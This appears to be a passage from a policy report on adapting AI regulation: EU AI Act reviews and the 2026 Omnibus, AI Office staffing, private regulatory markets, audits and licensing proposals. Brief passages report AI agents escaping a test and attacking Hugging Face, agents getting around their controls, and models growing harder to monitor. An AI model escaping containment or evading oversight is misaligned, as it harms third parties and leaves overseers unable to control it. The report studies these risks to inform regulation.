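The Omnibus made the evidence problem worse by postponing the high-risk rules without moving the review dates. The first four-yearly review is now due only eight months after the rules for uses such as hiring begin to apply, and on the same day that the rules for AI in products such as medical devices take effect. The Commission will therefore have little experience with the rules for uses such as hiring and none with the rules for products.

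### Must the Commission respond to what it learns?

*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) compares eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against fourteen criteria. The criteria cover how regulators monitor a law's effects, what prompts a revision, which parts can change and by what procedure, and who is responsible for learning from experience.

Most of the eight laws require some monitoring and schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. Only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives regulators near-live data. The AI Act does better than most, partly because its board of national representatives can recommend amendments. It is also one of only two with defined indicators for judging how well the law works. However, only the Commission can formally start a revision of any of the eight.

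A shorter article, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), puts the conclusion more strongly, arguing that the EU can detect change but has no mechanism that makes it respond. Two of the supporting examples need correcting. Schrepel writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III but cannot remove them. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic* (2024) lists removal among the Commission's powers, and the Omnibus text confirms that the power covers the relevant paragraph of Article 7. Schrepel also reads Article 112(10) as saying that the Commission "may" propose amendments, but the wording is "shall, if necessary". The difference changes little in practice, because the Commission decides what is necessary.

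The European Commission must assess every year whether the rules should change and send its findings to Parliament and the Council, but it may conclude each time that no change is needed. Under the EU treaties, Parliament or the Council can ask the Commission to submit a proposal but cannot compel it to do so. If the Commission refuses, it must give reasons.

A larger limitation of Schrepel's method is that it scores the texts of laws, not what officials do with them. The American survey found that agencies often ignore review clauses. Laws can also be revised when no review clause requires it, as when the EU amended the AI Act through ordinary legislation less than two years after it entered into force.

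This also weakens one of Schrepel's historical arguments. The 2021 draft of the Act sorted AI systems by purpose, which made little sense for ChatGPT because it has no single purpose. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, and Schrepel argues that they could do so only because the Act was still a draft. Amending a finished law would certainly have been harder, but the Omnibus shows that the institutions can do it quickly when they want to.

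### How far AI moves between reviews

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). At that rate, task length doubles about 3.33 times between annual reviews, which is roughly tenfold growth.

| Interval | Length | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
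|---|---|---|
| Objection period for a delegated act | 3 to 6 months | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law | About 8 months | About 5 times |
| Annual review | 12 months | About 10 times |
| Four-yearly review | 48 months | About 10,000 times |

The last figure only illustrates how poorly a four-year cycle fits the current pace. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

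METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and reports the length of the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year at the same rate would bring the figure to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

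A tenfold rise in task length does not make a model ten times as dangerous, because the measure leaves out whether the model will follow a harmful request, what safeguards surround it, who can use it and how well its targets can defend themselves. A model might give dangerous advice on biology in a few minutes, or work on harmless software for a month. Rules also go out of date at different speeds. A ban on discrimination in hiring will still make sense when AI can do longer tasks, but a rule about how long an agent may work without human review could be out of date within months.

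The EPA could miss its deadlines by years and still produce useful reviews, because the science of air pollution changes slowly. For frontier AI, a yearly review is probably adequate for the list of high-risk uses but too slow for technical thresholds and test requirements. The thresholds and requirements belong in delegated acts or the Code of Practice, where officials can change them within months.

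### Why the EU changed the AI Act in 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months.

The European Union gave practical reasons in the law's introductory paragraphs. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities, and these delays would have made compliance more expensive than expected. These were real problems of readiness, but they gave no evidence about whether the rules protect people, because no company had yet had to follow them.

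Legislators also faced political pressure. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Their request doesn't prove they caused the delay, but legislators had other options, such as starting on time the duties that need no technical standard, like an employer's duty to stop using a system it believes to be dangerous.

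When the EPA is late in revising an air quality limit, the old limit stays in force. In Europe, by contrast, delays by standards bodies and governments became a reason to postpone the protection itself and relieve companies of their duties.

Other parts of the Omnibus made the law stricter. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, in response to the spread of "nudification" apps. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, accepts that these harms are real but calls the bans rushed and says legislators should have used the Article 112 process. That process would have produced a public assessment first, though changing the list of bans would still have required legislation. Time was already short when Belgium commented on a Spanish proposal for a new ban early in the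 year. According to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, Belgium supported the proposal's aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the law.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. When a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, as the large developers do with their chatbots, the office can now inspect the company's premises in the EU and question its staff about that product. These powers don't extend to the underlying model. But the Omnibus reduced some duties. For example, companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

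The new bans were a response to evidence of harm. Evidence of poor preparation prompted the postponement, but the choice to give companies more time was political. In McCray and colleagues' terms, the postponement comes close to changing without learning, because nobody had tested the delayed rules. The main duties for frontier models stayed in place.

### California's yearly recommendations

California's arrangement is narrower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess new evidence each year and recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell in advance that the law would apply to it.

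Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. This keeps the assessment separate from the decision, as in the five American programmes, but legislators can ignore the advice and leave the law unchanged despite what the reviews found. The reviews also cover only who is subject to the law. If the incident-reporting rules missed important events, the department would have no duty to recommend a change.

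### The costs of changing rules

Companies need to know what the law requires, and by when, before they spend money to comply. After the Omnibus changed the deadline, a company that had prepared for August 2026 had no legal advantage over a competitor that had waited. If deadlines change repeatedly, waiting becomes the sensible strategy.

Agencies have their own reasons to leave rules alone. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone reopening old ones. Agencies may also find it hard to enforce a rule that could soon be relaxed, and they may look weak if they often reverse their decisions.

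Schrepel replies that laws can change and still provide legal certainty, as long as the change is predictable. If a law states when a review will happen, what evidence will count and who will decide, companies can plan for it. Schrepel compares this with traffic lights in Amsterdam that respond to waiting cyclists. The timing varies, but everybody knows what a red light means. The comparison is limited because a change in timing delays a cyclist by a few seconds, while a change in rules may force a developer to redo months of testing. Notice periods and transitional rules would reduce that burden, but they would also keep an outdated rule in force for longer.

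Some critics fear that rules only get tighter. Schrepel thinks this is more likely with fixed laws, because repealing a duty takes as much political effort as creating it. The Omnibus is a counterexample, since legislators loosened a fixed law before most of it had applied. Regulators' evidence may still be lopsided, because they can count reported harms but can't observe useful products that the rules kept companies from building. They also can't observe disasters that the rules prevented, so a successful rule can look unnecessary.

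That second blind spot makes regular revision risky for public protection. Each review gives companies another chance to argue that a costly rule has no proven benefit, and they can usually afford more lawyers and studies than their critics. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may be wary of repeated reviews for this reason. Requiring officials to publish an independent assessment of the evidence before they propose a change would help. So would a condition that any relaxation maintain the overall level of protection. The Omnibus attaches such a condition to one new power, which lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where product-safety laws already provide equivalent protection.

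### Sunset clauses and automatic triggers

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to reconsider a rule they might otherwise ignore for decades. It also lets opponents end the rule without winning a vote to repeal it, which is a serious weakness where a legislature often deadlocks. If Congress passed a frontier-model law that expired after three years, a minority could end the law by blocking its renewal, without persuading a majority that it had failed.

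The effect of an expiry date depends on which provision it covers. Legislators could apply it to an exemption or a postponement and leave the basic protection permanent. They could also let a technical threshold expire while keeping the duties it triggers. For example, the computation threshold might expire every two years, and a stricter one would replace it unless the Commission had justified a new threshold. Developers would then have a reason to help finish the review on time.

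An automatic trigger starts a review when a defined event occurs, even if no review is scheduled. Schrepel proposes triggers based on emergencies and on measurements such as the number of harmful incidents. National governments could also demand a review if together they represented at least 35% of the EU's population. After each review, the regulator would have to propose a specific change or explain why it was keeping the rule.

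A trigger could instead change the rule itself, without a review. That would be faster but would depend too heavily on a single measurement. Developers could train their models to score just below the limit, and a test can stop distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. METR's task-length measure would be a poor basis for tightening a safety rule automatically, because it doesn't measure risk. It would be better suited to starting a review, since a false alarm would waste only officials' time.

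The EU could add such a trigger to the computation threshold. If independent evaluators found that a model below the threshold had the same dangerous abilities as models above it, the Commission would have 60 days to propose a delegated act or publish its reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged. To meet that deadline, it would need people who could judge the evaluators' findings without relying on the developer to explain them.

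## What a standing regulator needs in staff, money and expertise

The Next Web reported that in July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 employees. They were about to oversee companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Besides legal authority, a regulator needs enough people with the right skills, salaries that will keep them, computing power for tests, and secure access to the models.

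### What each task requires

| Task | What it needs most | What a shortage leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release or after a major change | Specialists in fields such as virology and hacking, computing power, access to a version without safeguards | The regulator accepts the developer's own results |
| Reviewing monitoring data | Data analysts, secure storage | Reports arrive and nobody reads them |
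| Handling incident reports | Investigators who can start the same day | Other developers learn of a shared weakness too late |
| Inspecting a developer | Many experienced staff, a legal right to see records | Inspectors see what managers choose to show them |
| Ordering corrections | Legal authority, lawyers, engineers who can tell whether a fix works | The regulator settles for a vague promise |
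| Revising the rules | Researchers, time, evidence from outside the industry | Outdated thresholds stay in force |

Pay affects every row, because it determines whom the regulator can hire and keep.

More of one resource rarely makes up for a lack of another. In the months before July 2026, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and hiring more virologists would not have given them that access. Since August the office has been able to demand access, and the Commission has promised a blueprint for how developers should provide it.

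A regulator with a right of access to a model still has to decide where to test it. If it runs the tests on the developer's servers, the developer may see the questions and could train its next model to do well on them. If it uses its own machines instead, it has to pay for the hardware and protect the weights from theft.

### Europe's numbers

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The New York Times reported in late September that the unit had about 40 (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The whole office has grown quickly from around 85 people in December 2024. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained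 that only about 30 of those 85 were working on the AI Act.

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office planned to hire another 53 people to centralize enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). On 31 July 2026 the EU announced a new team, an expansion of 38 people according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). The safety unit's reported size barely changed over the next two months, so most of the 38 had probably either not started or gone to other work. The office has plenty of other work because the Digital Omnibus also made it responsible for products that developers build on their own models.

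Expert advisers add knowledge but few working hours. The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts first met only this summer, about a year after the duties for general-purpose models began. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the job was still vacant about nine months later, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The European Commission announced in August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had filled it.

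National governments are further behind. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will enforce most of the rules on AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries by March 2026. Some governments may have chosen an authority without appearing on the list, and a listing doesn't show that an authority has money or staff. The Commission was still urging governments in August to provide both. In comments the Council of the European Union collected early in the year, Ireland supported considering a German suggestion to extend the deadline for setting up national supervision.

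Legislators can call for resources without supplying them. During the Omnibus negotiations, members of Parliament proposed that the AI Office should have adequate staff, money and technical resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. This means the money would have to come from a separate decision.

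### Britain and the United States

| Body | Size | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, about 40 of them in the safety unit (2026); starting budget of €46.5 million | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 staff, about 90 of them technical (August 2025); starting budget of £100 million | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
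| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024 | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | New; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Receives mandatory incident reports; fines under the law reach $1 million for a first violation |

The British and European funding figures and the British staff figures come from Transformer. The British staff count is more than a year old, and a starting budget is a poor guide to what a body spends now. Many of the British institute's staff also do research that a regulator might never need.

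The British institute has the largest technical team but cannot compel a developer to do anything, while the AI Office has strong powers and a smaller team. Not being a regulator may have helped the institute recruit staff and get access to models, since developers risk less by showing a model to researchers who can't fine them.

### A staffing estimate

Bank supervision gives a rough idea of how many people close oversight takes. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on the team for each of the largest American banking groups. If the AI Office assigned teams of that size to six developers, such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral, it would need 90 to 120 people. The unit's 36 employees would provide six people per developer if they did no other work.

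The estimate is too low in some respects. It covers supervisors but not the people who build tests, run computers, write guidance or argue cases in court. Adding one such person for every two supervisors would raise the total to between 135 and 180. That ratio is a guess, but Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, and 160 is within that range. The estimate also omits smaller providers, although more than 30 companies received information requests in August. It assumes that nobody leaves, but in a team of six, one resignation could remove the only person who understands biological risks.

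There are also reasons to think that 90 to 120 staff may be too many. The largest banks employ hundreds of thousands of people in dozens of countries, while a frontier developer may have a few thousand employees and a handful of leading models. A single group of virologists could also serve all six teams, instead of each team having its own.

A regulator's headcount also doesn't measure how well its staff work. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had found most of its weaknesses before it failed, but their superiors were slow to approve a downgrade, and more examiners would not have sped that up.

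A small team probably loses the ability to check developers' claims first. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Pour Demain and other organizations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders in November. They said the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories campaign for stricter enforcement, but staffing limits support their argument. Six people can read a developer's report on a new model, but they would struggle to repeat the tests behind it before the next model arrived.

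### Who should pay

The total salary bill for a team of 120 would be small by the industry's standards. The AI Office has advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, so 120 people at the top of that range would cost $14.4 million a year. At $500,000 each, still less than many of them could earn at a developer, they would cost $60 million. Computing power, security and office space would be extra.

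Fees on developers could cover this without a yearly dispute over the public budget. Fees in proportion to revenue would be fairer than equal ones. If six developers split the $60 million equally, each would pay $10 million. That is trivial for Google but 2% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million, the level at which the American state laws apply their heavier duties.

Many regulators charge the companies they oversee. The Federal Reserve charges large banks for their supervision, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. New York's Department of Financial Services already bills banks and insurers for its costs. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal included a narrower fee, which would have made providers of certain high-risk systems pay for tests the Commission arranged but would not have funded supervision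 of frontier models.

The usual objection to fee funding is that the regulator becomes dependent on the companies that pay it. The FDA renegotiates its drug-review fees with the industry every five years, which gives companies a regular chance to ask for faster reviews. With only six payers the problem could be worse, since one company's failure or departure would leave the regulator short of money. A law can reduce the danger by fixing the fee formula in advance and making every developer above a threshold pay, so that the regulator gains no revenue by pleasing any one of them.

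### Pay and hiring

Governments can't match the best private offers. Technical staff at leading developers can earn more than $1 million a year, and a few pay packages have been worth hundreds of millions. EU officials pay little tax, which narrows the gap, but it remains very large.

People also join for reasons other than money. The AI Office's safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organization RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Britain's institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The institute can pay above ordinary civil-service rates, and its founders deliberately kept it free of much of the government's bureaucracy. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025.

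Europe could remove some of its obstacles to hiring at little cost. Hiring takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities, whereas the British institute accepts almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Relaxing the citizenship rule for specialists would immediately enlarge the pool of candidates, although some governments would worry about foreigners handling model weights, a concern that faster hiring would not raise.

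Recruiting from industry brings in current knowledge but raises the risk of capture. Waiting periods guard against capture, but they partly offset the appeal of higher pay.

### Shared tests and automated readers

Countries could save money by sharing evaluations. A good test of whether a model can break into a power company's network is expensive to build, and five governments have little reason to each build their own. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States already work with other governments on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as Christoph notes. Britain has technical staff that the AI Office lacks, so it could design a test while the AI Office used its powers, which Britain lacks, to obtain the model.

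Regulators may struggle to share testing across borders because the US government opposes international regulation of AI. Governments also keep their best hacking tests secret, and a leaked test is soon useless. If regulators rely on each other's work, they may also repeat one agency's mistake, as happened with the FAA's certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators could share methods and raw results but still have two countries test the most dangerous capabilities separately.

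AI tools could help a regulator with the volume of material. Financial regulators have wanted something similar for years. In 2014 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, described his dream of watching the global flow of funds in close to real time on a bank of monitors. Regulators of frontier AI may have no alternative to using AI tools, because people cannot read everything that thousands of agents write. However, METR found its AI readers often unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation.

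Using a developer's own model to examine that developer's records creates an obvious conflict of interest. Using a competitor's model reduces the conflict, but models trained in similar ways may overlook the same things. A sensible precaution is for staff to test the tool by hiding known incidents among ordinary records, counting how many it finds, and reading a random sample of the records it dismissed. They would have to repeat the test often, because a tool that worked on last year's models might fail on newer ones. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

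### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments leave much of the technical work to private companies and regulate those companies instead. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. They first published the idea in 2019.

They see two deficits in current arrangements. Legislators and officials lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as "no discrimination" into precise requirements for a fast-changing technology. Industry has the skill, but when companies or standards bodies write the requirements, nobody accountable to voters has made the value judgements in them. Engineers can decide how to stop a boiler exploding because everyone shares that goal, but people disagree about what counts as fair hiring.

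The scheme works in stages:

1. The government sets an outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every company in the sector to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and lets it choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, checks compliance and can impose penalties.
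5. The government audits the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a private regulator that falls short.

Private regulators are meant to compete on cost and convenience rather than strictness, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. Proponents hope profit will draw investors and engineers into building better oversight tools, as it now draws them into building models.

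In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would judge licence applicants against a general principle, roughly that their testing justifies high confidence that a skilled attacker couldn't use the model to help make certain toxins. At first the experts would have to decide case by case what "high confidence" means. As they learned more, they could replace some of that judgement with measurements.

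The scheme might also ease conflicts between countries. Two governments with different goals could still license the same private regulator, so a developer could satisfy both without going through two systems.

The evidence is mixed on whether governments can do this technical work themselves. Hadfield and Clark doubt it, because they think public employees lack the incentives and support to invent new tools. But Britain built a large technical team within two years, and China, as they point out, has written detailed tests for generative AI. Its standard calls for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and allows an error rate of no more than 5% on each set. A fixed question bank is easy to train for, however, which supports Hadfield and Clark's argument that somebody needs a reason to keep improving the tests.

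The small number of developers is a bigger problem for frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a sector with two or three companies can't support several competing regulators. If three private regulators split six developers evenly, each would have two clients and might lose half its income if one left, so it would probably be reluctant to be strict with them. The government would also save little work. In a sector with 1,000 companies, it could oversee five or ten private regulators instead, but here it would oversee three regulators instead of six developers. The proposal looks better suited to the many businesses that build products on frontier models.

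### The race to the bottom

Companies that can choose their regulator may choose a lenient one. Stricter regulators then lose customers and have to relax or close. Something like this happened among US public agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees on the lenders it supervised, and lenders could switch to it from other regulators. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, did so in 2007. Washington Mutual, which the agency also supervised, became the largest bank failure in American history in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

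A 2026 conference paper, *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, studies this danger for private AI regulators. It finds that they are vulnerable because AI's risks are hard to define and measure, so market pressure could set off a race to the bottom or a wider failure. It proposes a dynamic licence, which uses the outcomes people experience as a signal for enforcement. In the paper's game-theoretic model, this produces a separating equilibrium, meaning that AI models that respect the government's welfare goals can be told apart by their behaviour from those that violate them.

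The statistical method is called testing by betting. Suppose a private regulator promises that at most 1% of a hiring program's decisions are faulty. A sceptic starts with $1 of play money. Each time an inspector checks a decision, the sceptic's money doubles if the decision was faulty and shrinks by about 1% if it was sound. If exactly 1% of decisions are faulty, the sceptic breaks even on average, since 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If 2% are faulty, the sceptic will reach $20 after about 850 decisions on average, at which point the government can suspend the licence.

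An ordinary statistical test usually fixes the number of cases in advance, and checking the results early makes a false alarm more likely. With a test based on betting, officials can check the results after each case and the chance of a false alarm still stays within one in 20, so they don't have to wait for a licence to come up for renewal.

The method needs a steady supply of outcomes that somebody can judge. Hiring and lending produce many such outcomes, but a regulator cannot wait for 850 biological attacks before it acts. For frontier models, it might bet on near misses, such as how often agents get around their controls. Developers and their private regulators would each have a reason to misreport those events, so the regulator would have to be sure that their reports were honest.

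### Illinois's audits, and who checks the auditors

Illinois has chosen a simpler form of private checking. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Auditors have a smaller role than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which would set the technical requirements as well as check compliance. The federal FRONTIER Act is closer to their scheme, because licensed outside bodies would assess developers continuously.

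A yearly audit can show whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework. It is less useful for catching a dangerous model in time, because a developer may release several models between audits. Audits will also need many skilled people. METR sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study a single incident, and an audit of a whole company covers far more. Private firms can pay better than governments, but they would recruit from the same small group of experts as regulators.

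It also matters who hires the auditor. Before the 2008 crisis, companies paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark stress that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally oversaw them. They also blame a serious lack of money for the FAA's inadequate oversight, which government inspectors had reported repeatedly before the 737 MAX crashes.

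Accounting offers a partial answer. Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies, after the energy company Enron collapsed with accounts that its auditor had approved. An AI regulator could likewise check auditors by repeating part of each audit, chosen only after the auditor had finished. It could also assign auditors to developers and collect the fees, so that no auditor had to please a client to keep its business. Competing auditors might report one another's shortcuts, though they might stay quiet about the ones they share.

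All of this requires public employees who can tell a good audit from a bad one. A state that turned to private auditors because it had no experts would be unable to judge their work. Hadfield and Clark say that their scheme reduces the problem of recruiting experts into government but doesn't remove it, and that overseeing private regulators would still require substantial public money.

### When a weak regulator is worse than a simple gate

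Some people may conclude that an understaffed government should settle for a gate, a short list of tests that a model must pass before release. A gate requires experts at predictable times, and outsiders can see whether the tests took place. A weak standing regulator is harder to judge. It receives reports that it can't check, and when it raises no concerns, outsiders can't tell whether all is well or nobody has looked. Meanwhile, developers can tell customers and legislators that they are supervised.

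The danger is greatest when officials give up testing because they trust the monitoring. The invented figures from the earlier comparison of testing and monitoring illustrate this. Suppose officials believe that the regulator catches half of harmful models each period, when it really catches a tenth. For a model that does steady harm, they would rely on monitoring alone and get a value of 51, slightly less than the 55 they would have got by adding a test. If they also dropped the test for a model that could do all its harm at release, they would get 30 instead of 46.8, and better monitoring could not recover the difference.

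An underfunded standing regulator can give false assurance, but so can a one-time approval before release, as the 737 MAX's certification did. The fair comparison is with an equally underfunded approval process, whose reviewers would have to rely on the developer's own test results.

A small regulator can limit the harm by promising less. With 36 people, the AI Office could pick a few important claims from each developer every year and check them thoroughly. It could also publish a list of the leading models showing which tests its staff ran on each, which results they accepted from the developer and what they did not examine. Much of the list would be blank at first. Developers could no longer present supervision as proof of safety, and members of Parliament could use the blanks to decide how many more staff to fund.

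## Competing views of what the state should do if alignment needs continuing management

A government that can afford only a few experts has to decide which part of oversight to build first. People who agree that alignment is a continuing task still disagree about this, because that belief alone does not determine what a state should do.

### From continuing management to state duties

Several people published versions of the risk-management view in 2026. Xavier wrote that institutions must "learn continuously, not merely certify once", and proposed reviews every three or six months, as well as stricter controls that start automatically when a specified capability or pattern of incidents appears. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities and that regulation should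 evolve with the technology. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce AI's risks to zero, though good choices can make them very small.

It takes four steps to get from this view to a standing regulator:

1. Nobody can certify once and for all that a frontier model is aligned.
2. Important evidence about a model arrives after its release.
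3. Only the developer holds some of that evidence.
4. The state therefore needs continuing access to developers and the power to act on what it learns.

The first three are empirical claims, and the fourth is a judgement about policy.

There is good evidence that nobody can certify alignment today. On 29 November the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that they knew of no method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also had no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

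An optimist could accept all this and still expect a lasting solution. If one were found, permanent oversight would matter less, although somebody would still have to check that every developer used it properly. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, doubt that this would be enough, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

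The claim that evidence arrives after release has the most support. Nearly a third of new American drugs had a safety event within ten years of approval, and people use general-purpose models in far more varied ways than drugs. But the evidence may come too late to help if the harm is irreversible. It may also come before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. That would be a reason for the state to start monitoring earlier.

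Outsiders lack some of the evidence. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the charts included unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above the best one Anthropic had released. The public learned this only because Anthropic chose to publish the data.

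Even invited evaluators can't always share what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers.

Voluntary disclosure could narrow this gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. But unless a law requires these figures, a company can stop publishing them when they become embarrassing.

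Even if all three empirical claims are true, they support giving the state these duties only if the possible harm is serious enough to justify compulsion, officials can use the information well, and courts, insurers or private auditors can't do the job alone. Wills's case for supervision relies on similar conditions. Someone could accept all three claims but still oppose giving the state these duties because they trust auditors more than officials or fear what a government would do with control over AI.

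### Permission before training

Monitoring cannot help with harm that is complete before anyone notices it, so a test was the better choice in the earlier calculation when all the loss came at release. Some harm may come even before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

The campaign group ControlAI therefore wants developers to get permission before training. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated proposal, would turn national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

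- **Training licence:** for developers that plan to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. They would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut the model down.
- **Compute licence:** for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- **Application licence:** for companies that build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased its capabilities.

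This goes further than the main American proposals of 2023, which concentrated on developers' practices. It also reaches far down the supply chain, because the compute licence would cover many data centres that could never train a frontier model alone. A data centre at the 10^17 limit would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. Licensing these smaller sites would make it harder to hide a large run by splitting it among them.

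Some prohibitions would apply to models of any size. Nobody would be allowed to build an AI that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, or one without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the AI won't use its dangerous capabilities. AI systems would not be allowed to escape their designated environments or improve other AI systems. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The regulator could have an offender's systems deleted and pursue criminal charges.

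The plan's hardest problem is that the regulator has to decide before there is a model to test. It would know the planned amount of computation, but that is a poor guide to danger. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. ControlAI's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more of them, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many.

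ControlAI could reply that a regulator can judge a developer's preparations without predicting what the model will do, for example by checking that the shutdown procedure works and that thieves can't easily take the weights. The board could also lower the threshold as training became cheaper. This is a good defence of the training licence, but not of the ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems, which would outlaw work that leading developers already do every day. Supporters of the ban would say that this is the work a government most needs to stop.

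Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A national licence can't prevent that, so ControlAI's plan depends on other governments adopting something similar.

The plan would first strengthen approval. The case for it would weaken if developers' pre-training plans revealed little about which models later caused trouble, or if dangerous capabilities kept appearing in models too cheap to reach any workable threshold.

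### Raising capability only as safeguards improve

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

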